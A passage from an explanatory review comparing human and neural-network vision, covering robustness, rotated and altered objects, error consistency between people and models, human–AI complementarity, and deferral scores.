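| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Their explanation is that an object's overall outline produces strong frequency components and much of its texture produces weak ones, so deleting the weak ones leaves the network little but shape to learn from.

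The balanced network was also more accurate under 16 kinds of image degradation. At high strengths, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under defects of image quality. This is partly because it was trained on blurred pictures, which prepared it for blur in the test. The largest gains have a similar explanation, at least in part, because JPEG compression, one of the image-quality defects, discards weak frequency components much as the contrast filter does. But the training schedule contains no noise, rain or snow, and accuracy still roughly doubled under those conditions.

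When the team shuffled the simulated ages, the network developed a weaker shape bias than one trained in age order, so the order of the filters has some effect beyond the variety of the pictures. They report this control only for shape bias, so it remains unclear how far the robustness depends on the order. They also note that a strong shape bias appears by a simulated age of about 20 months, close to when it appears in children. This match means little, because they chose how many simulated months each training pass represented.

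The schedule also helped on IllusionBench, a harder test of shape that uses scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. The version that favoured shape most, trained on ImageNet, named the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs got only 14%, despite its high shape bias on the conflict images. According to Lu and colleagues, people find the hidden shapes easily, so 36% is still far below human performance.

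*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that a related method made networks more robust. The method trains networks without labels on videos of objects, and combines limits on colour and acuity with the smooth changes infants see from moment to moment.

These are the most convincing results for a lesson from biology, but they fit the 2019 argument oddly because the schedule changes only the pictures, not the learner, so strictly speaking it is not an inductive bias. On degraded pictures, Lu and colleagues compared their networks with a ResNet-50 given ordinary or adversarial training, so we can't tell from their results whether an infant's schedule can compete with web-scale data.

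### More data without the biology

Matthias Bethge co-wrote both the 2019 argument and the 2021 comparison of 52 models on distorted photographs, whose main finding goes against that argument. More training data helped most, while self-supervised learning, which is closer to how children learn, made little difference. Geirhos and colleagues had "mixed feelings" about this. They found it intellectually disappointing, given how many ideas neuroscience has produced about better architectures, and few universities can afford to train models on that much data. On the other hand, the gap between models and people was closing.

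Geirhos (2022), in *Do machines see like humans?*, warns against copying biology, a mistake he calls the "biological realism trap". For centuries inventors failed to fly with feathered or flapping wings. Aeroplanes became possible when people understood the principles of flight and stopped copying birds. Zador had used the same comparison to argue the opposite. An aeroplane flies faster and further than any bird, but it can't dive into the water and catch a fish. He thinks people want intelligent machines to have abilities so close to human ones that only something built like a brain will manage it. The analogy doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is unclear whether recognising objects in a new context is more like flying fast or catching fish.

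The 2021 finding is also narrower than the lesson, because the experiment left most of the proposals from neuroscience untested. None of the 52 models had been fitted to neural recordings, given a model of V1, or built with the brain's feedback connections. The finding does not contradict the first step of the 2019 argument, which is about learners with identical data. But it does count against the practical conclusion, because engineers reached human accuracy on distorted photographs with larger datasets and conventional designs, without having to find out what the brain assumes.

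Training on many tasks, one of the three proposals from 2019, may have succeeded in another form. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a post on the blog infinitefaculty, argues that systems trained on larger and richer data learn different and better features than systems built for one narrow problem, which is why engineers now train a general model first and specialise it afterwards. Learning from web captions comes close to training on many tasks, because the network has to distinguish whatever people write about. This can't fully explain CLIP's robustness, because a ResNet-50 trained with the same objective did badly in 2021.

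Some researchers doubt that brains have these built-in assumptions. TechTalks' *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain* (2020) describes the "direct fit" thesis that brains, too, may work by fitting an enormous number of connections to an enormous range of experience, without learning simple underlying rules. If so, people generalise well mainly because evolution and childhood covered such a wide range of experience, and a network with comparable coverage should also generalise well.

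A network can draw on both biology and large-scale training. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from large pretrained models and added information about which things people consider similar. The information came from a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. The team trained a model to imitate these choices, used it to judge many more pictures, and adjusted the pretrained models to agree with its judgements. The adjusted models matched people's judgements better and also generalised better on several tests. This suggests that the large training sets lacked something people know. But the missing information came from human behaviour, so the result supports learning from people more than it supports copying brains.

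### What a structural limit would have to mean

Researchers still disagree about whether networks have a deeper problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He doubted that evolution explains the whole difference, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This suggests that people have a better general way of learning, whereas Zador's argument suggests that they rely on inherited structure, and the two explanations would call for different remedies.

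Others point to rapid progress on tests designed to be new to the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve every game and that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

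That last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects any model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A chart joining all these scores would be misleading, because the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% reflects six months of progress, while the rise to 99.9% comes from changing the software around one model. Even the first rise is hard to interpret, because the scores can't show how much the newer models practised on similar games in training, which is the same issue as in the coverage dispute. Still, a claim in March that this family of models couldn't handle such games would have been wrong by September.

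Claims that networks have a "structural limit" are often too vague to test. The strong form of the claim is that a certain type of network cannot generalise as well as people however much data it gets. To test this, its defenders would have to specify the type of network and choose a context that stays absent from the training data as the data grow. If accuracy in that context keeps rising towards the human level, there is no limit. If it levels off well below the human level while accuracy on familiar pictures keeps improving, there may be one.

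Mayilvahanan and colleagues came closest to this with the CLIP models they trained without paintings and drawings. As the training sets grew, these models stayed behind by the same proportion on most tests of such pictures. But a constant ratio between two networks does not mean that either has reached a ceiling. To show that a missing assumption is to blame, researchers would also have to add it to the same network, train on the same data, and find that it helps more than a shuffled version does. The mouse experiment had such a control, but it used tiny pictures and did not increase the amount of data.

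The weaker claim, that borrowed assumptions let a network generalise better from the same amount of data, already has some support from Lu and colleagues. This claim could matter more in practice, because a hospital can't collect 400 million mammograms from a new scanner. A method that generalises better from a few thousand would be valuable even if unlimited data would make it unnecessary. But a schedule developed for everyday objects may not work on tumours, because texture may be the very feature that reveals a tumour.

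Any such test also has to choose its pictures fairly. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how Ullman and others cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Just before that point, a little more cropping or blurring lowered human accuracy by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered machine accuracy on the same pictures by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features and processes that current models lack. But they had chosen the pictures by finding where people fail. In a later study that used a network to choose them, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's.

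## Unusual viewpoints, altered objects and time to look

Blur, noise and most other distortions in these comparisons damage the local detail of a picture but leave its overall arrangement intact. A chair in heavy noise still has its legs at the bottom and its back at the top. In a photograph of the same chair from below, the wood grain and edges stay sharp, but the legs point towards the camera and the seat hides most of the back. A network that tolerates damaged detail could still fail to recognise this chair, so its scores on distorted photographs are weak evidence of how well it recognises objects from unusual viewpoints.

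### Recognising rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and networks on the same rotated objects. They took 3D models of 51 objects, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a cannon, and rendered each one upright and in 180 random rotations. The pictures have no background, so observers can't guess the object from its surroundings. The final test has 147 images, 51 of them upright and 96 rotated.

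For each image, the observer chose between two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering mask followed, and then the two labels appeared. Afterwards everyone saw the same images again without a time limit, and took about two seconds over each. The team gave the same choices to five vision networks and seven vision-language models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

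| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

People with enough time did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, while the vision networks lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. SWAG did only slightly better than the other four networks, despite its 3.6 billion training images. The drop in accuracy understates the loss in recognition, because lucky guesses raise every score. An observer who recognises 40% of the objects and guesses the rest will be right about 70% of the time.

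When the team turned the objects by only 10 degrees, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the result.

A more serious concern is how the team chose the rotated images. They picked 51 that Noisy Student, the network that came first in the 2021 comparison on distorted photographs, had classified correctly and 45 that it had got wrong. The wrong label was usually the network's mistaken answer or its second choice. In earlier work, Noisy Student had failed on only 14.5% of random poses, so the test contains far more failures than a random sample of poses would. Other networks tend to fail on the same images.

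On the 51 images that Noisy Student got right, people scored nearly 100% and SWAG 82%. The five networks averaged 80% on these images and 54% on the other 45. If the two groups were weighted by how common they are among random poses, the networks' average would be about 76% instead of 67%. The selection of images therefore exaggerates the difference between people and networks but doesn't create it. If anything, the 51 easier images favour the networks, because they exclude the poses that a similar network got wrong.

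The vision-language models' results varied much more. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on rotated objects, below chance, partly because the team counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%, almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data may have included more rotated objects, or even these same objects, since the 3D models were available online. Google has published too little about the training data to settle this.

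Gemini was an exception among the models of its time because it matched people on rotated objects in 2024. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general weakness of vision-language models when an object's position, size, orientation or context changes. No one seems to have published a rerun of the rotated-object test with the models of 2026.

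### What people do with the extra time

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the vision networks. They did much better with 150 milliseconds, so whatever helps them must begin soon after the first glance.

One possible explanation is recurrent processing, the feedback that the mask is meant to suppress. Signals in the visual system travel mainly forwards for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, so a mask after 40 milliseconds would interrupt the feedback before it had an effect, while one after 150 milliseconds would leave time for some of it. This feedback seems to help the brain group the parts of an object and fill in hidden ones, which would be useful when rotation hides half of the object. The five vision networks spend the same time on every image, so a longer display would not help them.

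The brain may also collect more evidence while an image stays visible. Coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different times, and random variation in the signals averages out. The two explanations are compatible, because feedback connections could be how the brain combines the evidence.

When people have more than 150 milliseconds to look at an object, they can move their eyes from one part of it to another. They may also rotate it in their minds. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur in which the time people took to name a sketch of an everyday object increased in proportion to how far the sketch was turned from upright. We would expect this if people mentally turn the object upright before recognising it.

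People may also check a guess against the picture. In one rotated image, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches. Someone who knows the answer is one of those two can look again and see which fits the whole object.

The improvement from 88.4% to 98.9% doesn't show how much any of these processes contributes, or even how much the extra time does. The trials without a time limit also had no mask, showed the labels from the start, and used images people had seen before. The team expects the earlier viewing to have made little difference, which is reasonable for an image seen for a fraction of a second, but the labels could have helped. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is cleaner, since the two groups differed only in how long they saw the images.

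### Familiar objects with an extra part

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered the objects themselves instead of the viewpoint. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible. They asked five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. Other pictures had similar changes, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe, an extra star on a flag or a missing chess piece.

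All five models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 2.1% for animals, 6.1% for logos, 9.3% for flags, 26.3% for chess pieces and 2.3% for the rows and columns of game boards. With two further tasks included, on optical illusions and patterned grids, the average was 17%.

Across all seven tasks, 76% of the answers were those the team had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern, so these were not mainly counting errors. The shortcut "a puma has four legs" works for practically every puma on the web. Models can also go wrong without a remembered fact. The team had invented the grids for the test, with one cell that broke the pattern, and the models often gave the number that would have fitted the neighbouring cells.

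The visual part of a model can detect a change that the model's answer doesn't reflect. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. On the leg-counting task, this classifier was right 95% of the time. The language model therefore had the information available, but probably relied instead on what it had learned from text. Removing the background, or changing it for the drawn pictures, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image barely helped.

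People also miss such changes, but less often. With limited time, they scored between about 45% and 96%. GPT-5 and Grok 4, the newest models in the study, did about as badly as the other five. This weakness is worrying in any job that involves finding the one abnormal part, such as checking a circuit board, because the model is most likely to report the normal state.

### Whether reasoning gives a model time to look

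Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can use more computation on a difficult picture, much as a person can take more time. But a person who looks longer keeps taking in information from the picture, while a model may only write more text based on what it first extracted from the picture.

In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the written reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because the length of each model's reasoning varied by question and was probably greatest for the pictures that were hardest for that model. o3 wrote no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

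The team also tested o4-mini, another OpenAI model, with software that let it crop and enlarge the picture. Its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time, which fits the idea that looking at the picture again helps more than thinking longer about the first look. But it used the software on only 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points, to 25.1%.

Reasoning has helped more with spatial relations. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) describes a test in which models match real photographs with descriptions of where things are relative to one another. People find the test very easy. The paper reports that most open and commercial models did strikingly badly, and only the top reasoning models could solve it.

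It is less clear that models can do anything like mental rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) points out that recognising what a picture shows is a different task from predicting what it would show after a half turn. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of photographs of the same product, taken as it turned on a turntable. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, was right 97.9% of the time about whether the object had turned. It was right 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. On the task closest to mental rotation, picking the picture that shows the object after a stated turn, GPT-5.4 was right 37.5% of the time and people 87.2%.

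When asked for the exact angle, three of the open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 92% of the time, and even more often without the pictures. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but they tended to confuse neighbouring angles, such as 30 and 45 degrees.

As with the extra legs, part of the problem arises after the vision encoder. A simple classifier using the encoder's output often estimated the size of the turn more accurately than the full model did. When Wang and colleagues extracted this information with a small added network and gave it back to the model as text, average accuracy over the eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points in the three models they tested. A model that can't retrieve the information on its own may gain little from longer reasoning.

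*Lost in Space?* (2026) also found that people and models respond differently to large changes of viewpoint. Both had to judge how a camera had moved between two pictures of a scene. People did better when the change was large, apparently because they used the layout of the whole scene. Vision-language models made poor use of that layout and often did worse than guessing, though the paper reports some promise in newer models.

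Despite these results, current models may still recognise a rotated chair. Gemini could name rotated objects in 2024, and a model trained on pictures of chairs from every side can name one without working out how far it has turned. Working out the rotation would matter for an object that the model has only seen from the front. A person could try to imagine it from another side, but the models in these tests don't seem able to do so reliably.

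### The strongest models of September 2026

The largest recent survey suggests that some of these weaknesses are shrinking. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 abilities. The table shows some of the scores for which they also give a human score, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

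| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 71.2–77.1 | 88.1 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 |

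GPT-6 Astra matches people on spatial reasoning in 2D and comes fairly close to them in 3D, where it is more than 12 points ahead of the next system. It may therefore not have the trouble with rotation that GPT-5.4 and older models had. But the spatial reasoning tasks differ from the rotation tasks, so a good score on them doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can judge how far an object has turned.

The survey also included the test with altered objects, but Rasheed and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. They also don't explain how they combined the benchmarks into the counting score. If it is a plain average of three benchmarks on their list (PixMo-Count, CountQA and the altered objects), GPT-6 Astra would need at least 48% on the altered objects to average 82.7, even with perfect scores on the other two. That would be a large improvement on the 2025 models, which scored 17%.

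More reasoning improved GPT-6 Astra's results on some tasks, including 2D spatial reasoning, at up to 13 times the cost of the lowest setting. The gains were smaller on some perception tasks that it already did well. For counting, letting the model use tools helped at little extra cost. The model marked each object in the picture and then counted the marks. This is close to what a careful person does, and it makes answering from memory harder.

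The 22-point difference on visual recognition is not strong evidence that people still see better than machines in general, because the team preferred benchmarks that are still hard for current systems. Tests that models had already mastered were less likely to be included, which has a similar effect to choosing images on which a network has failed. A score of 77 on these benchmarks can't be compared with the near-perfect scores that networks get on ordinary photographs.

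The human figures are also hard to compare across benchmarks, because they come from the reports that accompany each one, and different people produced them under different conditions. On medical understanding, for example, the human figure is 45.5 and GPT-6 Astra's is 86.0, a gap that surely depends on who answered the questions. The paper's text and its main table also disagree on a few numbers. On video segmentation, the best system trails a specialised one by 7.9 points in one and 6.5 in the other. Given discrepancies of that size, the 0.2-point lead over people in 2D spatial reasoning is best read as a tie.

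Most of the benchmarks don't measure generalisation to a new context. That would require comparing a system's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases of the same task, as Ollikka and colleagues did with upright and rotated objects. A low score in the survey may only mean that the task is hard, and a high one may mean that the training data contained many similar cases.

Pathology is an example of how hard these explanations are to separate. The systems had to find cell nuclei in images of stained tissue and name their types, and the score gives rare types as much weight as common ones. GPT-6 Astra could often find and outline a nucleus but confused its type with others. A network built for the task scored 57.1, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score. General-purpose systems may have seen too few labelled slides, in which case better coverage would help, or they may be poor at telling apart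 shapes that differ only slightly. We can't tell which from the human score of 82.0, because it must come from people trained in pathology, and people without that training couldn't name the cell types either, however long they looked.

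## Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A person and a network that each classify 80% of a set of images correctly may fail on the same images or on different ones. If they fail on all the same images, a person who checks the network's answers can't correct any of its mistakes. How much a human check helps therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which accuracy scores don't measure.

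### Error consistency

Two accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann corrected for this in 2020 with a measure called error consistency, in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2025 comparison of large models with the same short title). Suppose the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

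expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

κ is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and negative if they tend to fail on different images. For two observers with 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 74.4%, κ is 0.064 / 0.32 = 0.2. Only right and wrong count here, so two observers who mistake a bear for a dog and for a chair still agree.

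In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of images on which one copies the other. This assumes that the copied images are chosen at random and that the observer answers independently on the rest.

When the accuracies differ, κ has a ceiling below 1, because the better observer must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. If people are right on 30% of a set of very noisy images and a model is right on 80%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 50%. They would agree on 38% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.19. A low κ may therefore only mean that one observer is much better than the other.

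### The 2021 comparison

In the 2018 experiments, different people saw different images, so nobody could compare their errors image by image. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed several people the same images. Averaged over the 17 datasets, κ between people and the 52 models ranged from 0.14 to 0.28. κ between people was considerably higher, by roughly 0.2 according to Klein and colleagues.

Accuracy on distorted images is a poor guide to how closely a model's mistakes match people's. CLIP's mistakes were closest to people's, with a κ of 0.28. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had a κ of only 0.17, lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.21). The ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training had a κ of 0.24, although its accuracy was 33 percentage points below Noisy Student's.

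Networks agreed with each other much more than with people, as long as they had learned from similar data. The table shows κ between a standard ResNet-50 and four other networks.

| Other network | Sketches | Painting styles | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
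| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 (sees only 9-by-9-pixel patches) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Changing the training images usually made more difference than changing the design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently flexible network will learn the same shortcuts from the same data. The very low κ values are weaker support for this than they seem, because the network trained on repainted photographs was probably far more accurate on painting styles, and a difference in accuracy is enough to limit κ. Still, judging by the first two rows, two networks trained on ImageNet will share many errors, which makes one less useful for checking the other.

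The relation between accuracy and human-like errors also varied by dataset. On the five datasets where people still outperformed the best models, more accurate models made more human-like errors, almost without exception. On one of these, the sketches, a few models trained on large datasets agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other 12 datasets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

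Part of this contrast may come from how κ is calculated, because its maximum possible value falls as the gap between model and human accuracy grows. Where people were more accurate, better models narrowed the gap and so raised the maximum. On the other 12 datasets, the best models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement widened the gap and lowered the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real change in which images the models misclassified.

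Klein and colleagues also checked how much of the ranking could be chance. They resampled the recorded trials 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. The difference between people and models remained, but every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. CLIP's first place looks fairly secure, while most of the smaller differences could be noise. In their simulations, the interval for a single pair of observers was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, as large as the difference between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

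### Newer models and harder images

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on LAION-C. They report that κ between people and models ranges from 0 to 0.4, although the range in their plot's caption is 0.15 to 0.45. Both ranges are similar to the one from 2021, and they conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That conclusion is plausible but not well tested, because the accuracies are so far apart. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-02 scored 93.6% and the average person 53.1%. Across that whole distortion, κ could not exceed about 0.14 even if EVA-02 failed only on images that people also got wrong. Each image also had only one human response, so there is no measure of how well people agreed with each other on these distortions.

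Xu and colleagues used people's agreement with each other in the 2021 data as a baseline. They divided each model's agreement with people by this baseline for the moderately hard and very hard images on their difficulty scale. No model came close to the human level.

On moderately hard images, convolutional networks and models trained with captions (CLIP variants and a similar model called BLIP) made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On very hard images, the errors of caption-trained models and transformers were about equally human-like, and more so than those of convolutional networks. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results both match the order given here.

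The result for very hard images needs some caution. The κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise, but a network that is close to guessing is right mostly by luck, so its κ would be near zero whatever features it used. The groups differ in training data as well as design, since the convolutional networks learned from ImageNet and CLIP learned from the web. One of the nine networks grouped as transformers, an EfficientNet, is a convolutional network.

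Xu and colleagues also measured whether two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On moderately hard images, people often gave the same wrong answer as each other, and several models came close to the human level of agreement. The team attributes this to mild image damage, which can make an object look like one particular other thing and so mislead people and models alike. Shared mistakes make human checks less reliable, because a person who makes the same mistake as the model will seem to confirm its answer.

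### What a second observer can catch

Suppose a person and a model have the same accuracy p, and the person answers without seeing what the model said. They differ in correctness on a share

1 − observed = (1 − κ)(1 − expected) = (1 − κ) · 2p(1 − p)

of the images. Because their accuracies are equal, the person is the one who is right on half of these, a share of p(1 − p)(1 − κ). The model is wrong on a share 1 − p of all images, so

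share of the model's errors on which the person is right = p(1 − κ)

The copying interpretation gives the same formula. On an image the model gets wrong, the person repeats the error with probability κ and otherwise answers independently and is right with probability p.

The next table applies the formula to two observers who are each right 80% of the time. The last column is the accuracy of a perfect arbiter, who picks the right answer whenever either observer has given it.

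| κ | Model errors the person gets right | Images on which exactly one is right | Perfect arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 25.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 19.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 12.8% | 86.4% |

At a κ of 0.2, which was typical between people and models in 2021, the person is right on almost two thirds of the model's errors. At 0.6, which is closer to the κ between two ImageNet networks, the second observer is right on a third of them. On this measure, a person is a much better second observer than another network with the same training.

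Always taking the person's answer over the model's does not raise accuracy. At a κ of 0.2, exactly one of the two is right on 25.6% of the images, and the model is right in half of those cases. The person's answer therefore corrects the model on 12.8% of the images and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on another 12.8%, so accuracy stays at the person's own 80%. Getting anywhere near 92.8% requires a way to tell which of the two to believe on a given image.

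When a person and a model agree, their answer is more likely to be right, but it can still be wrong. At a κ of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of the images. If they always gave the same wrong answer in those cases, 9.7% of their shared answers would be wrong, compared with 20% of the model's answers overall. At a κ of 0.6, 15.6% of their shared answers would be wrong, so a matching answer from a person would provide little extra assurance.

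### Combining people and networks

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this potential a calculation can use. They added four strengths of phase noise, which scrambles the positions of a picture's details, to 1,200 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. 145 people each classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same images after varying amounts of extra training on the noise.

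Nobody in this experiment saw anyone else's answer. A statistical model used images with known labels to estimate how reliable each kind of observer was and how strongly their confidence scores were correlated. It then combined two observers' answers to work out the most probable label for each new image.

The underlying confidence scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. (These correlations are not values of κ.) Pairs made up of a person and a network were generally more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of networks, especially under strong noise. The exception was AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks, which was sometimes so inaccurate that a person did better when paired with another person.

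The next table shows the accuracy of mixed pairs in percent, averaged over the five networks, depending on what the calculation could use.

| Information used | Weakest noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two answers | 89.5 | 63.6 |
| Answers and the person's confidence | 90.3 | 68.6 |
| Answers and the network's confidence | 92.5 | 70.7 |
| Answers and both confidences | 92.7 | 72.2 |
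| All of these, corrected for typical errors in each category | 93.3 | 74.8 |

Confidence helps the arbiter decide which answer to trust, because an observer who is sure is more likely to be right than one who is guessing. The network's confidence was more useful than the person's, perhaps because the network gave a probability for all 16 categories and the person gave a single rating. But asking people how sure they are takes almost no effort, and under the strongest noise it raised accuracy by 5 points over using the two answers alone.

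These figures show that a calculation can achieve some of the gain possible with a perfect arbiter. They don't show how much of it, because Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with other pairs, not with such an arbiter.

They also derived when a mixed pair should beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their theory, an observer's strength is how far the score for the right category tends to stand out from the noise. Combining two equally strong observers with correlation ρ multiplies that strength by

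√(2 / (1 + ρ))

With correlations close to the estimated values, the gain is 23% for a person and a network (ρ = 0.33), 11% for two people (ρ = 0.62) and 8% for two networks (ρ = 0.71).

If the partners differ too much in accuracy, the weaker one adds little. By the team's formula, with 16 categories, a network with 80% accuracy gains more from a person than from an equally accurate network if the person's accuracy is at least about 57%. A person with 80% accuracy gains more from a network than from another person if the network's accuracy is at least about 63%. People can therefore still help networks that have become more accurate than they are, and networks can be useful before they match people.

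This is encouraging for human involvement, but the evidence comes from familiar conditions. In the main comparison, the networks had already trained on the noise, and the calculation estimated each observer's reliability from images like those in the test. In a new context, a network may be confidently wrong, and there will be no labelled images for recalibrating it.

The five networks are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on distorted photographs with the vision models of 2026. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the same framework to newer systems, large language models, but for a different kind of task. It takes the model's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each candidate answer is under the model, and again estimates the correlation between people and the model from data.

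### Why a more human-like model may be a worse partner

Many researchers who compare people and networks treat human-like errors as a goal. Xu and colleagues argue that a model is more predictable and easier to trust if it fails as people do. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with combining human and machine judgements, because the machine's advice should then be as independent as possible of what the person already thinks.

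Under their formula, the accuracy a person needs to be a better partner than a second network depends heavily on the correlation between person and network. In the example of a network with 80% accuracy, the correlation was 0.33 and the person needed to be right about 57% of the time. That threshold would fall to 29% if the correlation were 0, and rise to about 75% if it were 0.6. Training methods that make networks see more as people do, such as the infant-sight schedule of Lu and colleagues, could raise the correlation, although nobody has measured this effect.

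Both arguments can be right, because one is about predicting mistakes and the other is about catching them. A user who knows that a model struggles with the same images as people can guess when to be careful before it answers. Once it has answered, a person checking the answer is more likely to catch a mistake that people wouldn't make. For example, a driver can predict that a car may fail to detect a pedestrian in fog, but can't prevent the failure if the driver doesn't see the pedestrian either.

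Lower independence can still be worth accepting if the model also becomes more accurate, as happened on five of the datasets in 2021. If a person is 80% accurate and a model improves from 80% to 90% while κ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of the model's errors on which the person is right falls from 64% to 28%. A perfect arbiter would reach 92.8% accuracy in both cases, but without an arbiter, the pair can now reach 90% by using the model's answers, up from 80%.

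## How unfamiliar cases are passed to a person

Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person under a set rule. Systems use a rule because they have no perfect way to determine whether the person or the model is right, and they usually apply it before any person has looked at the case. The model processes the case, and the system computes a score that estimates whether the case is unfamiliar or the model's answer is likely to be wrong. If the score crosses a threshold, the case goes to a person, who then has to decide in time.

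### Scores for unfamiliar cases

Just before it answers, an image classifier has one number for each category, called a logit. The network turns these logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all categories. The simplest score is the top-class probability, which is the largest p_k. A system might defer every image for which it is below 0.8, say. This needs no extra computation, and it works well on ambiguous pictures, where several categories get similar probabilities. It is less reliable on unfamiliar pictures, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and none of them is reserved for "something else". An image that looks slightly like a dog and even less like anything else can therefore get a high probability for "dog".

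The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

E = −log Σ exp(z_j)

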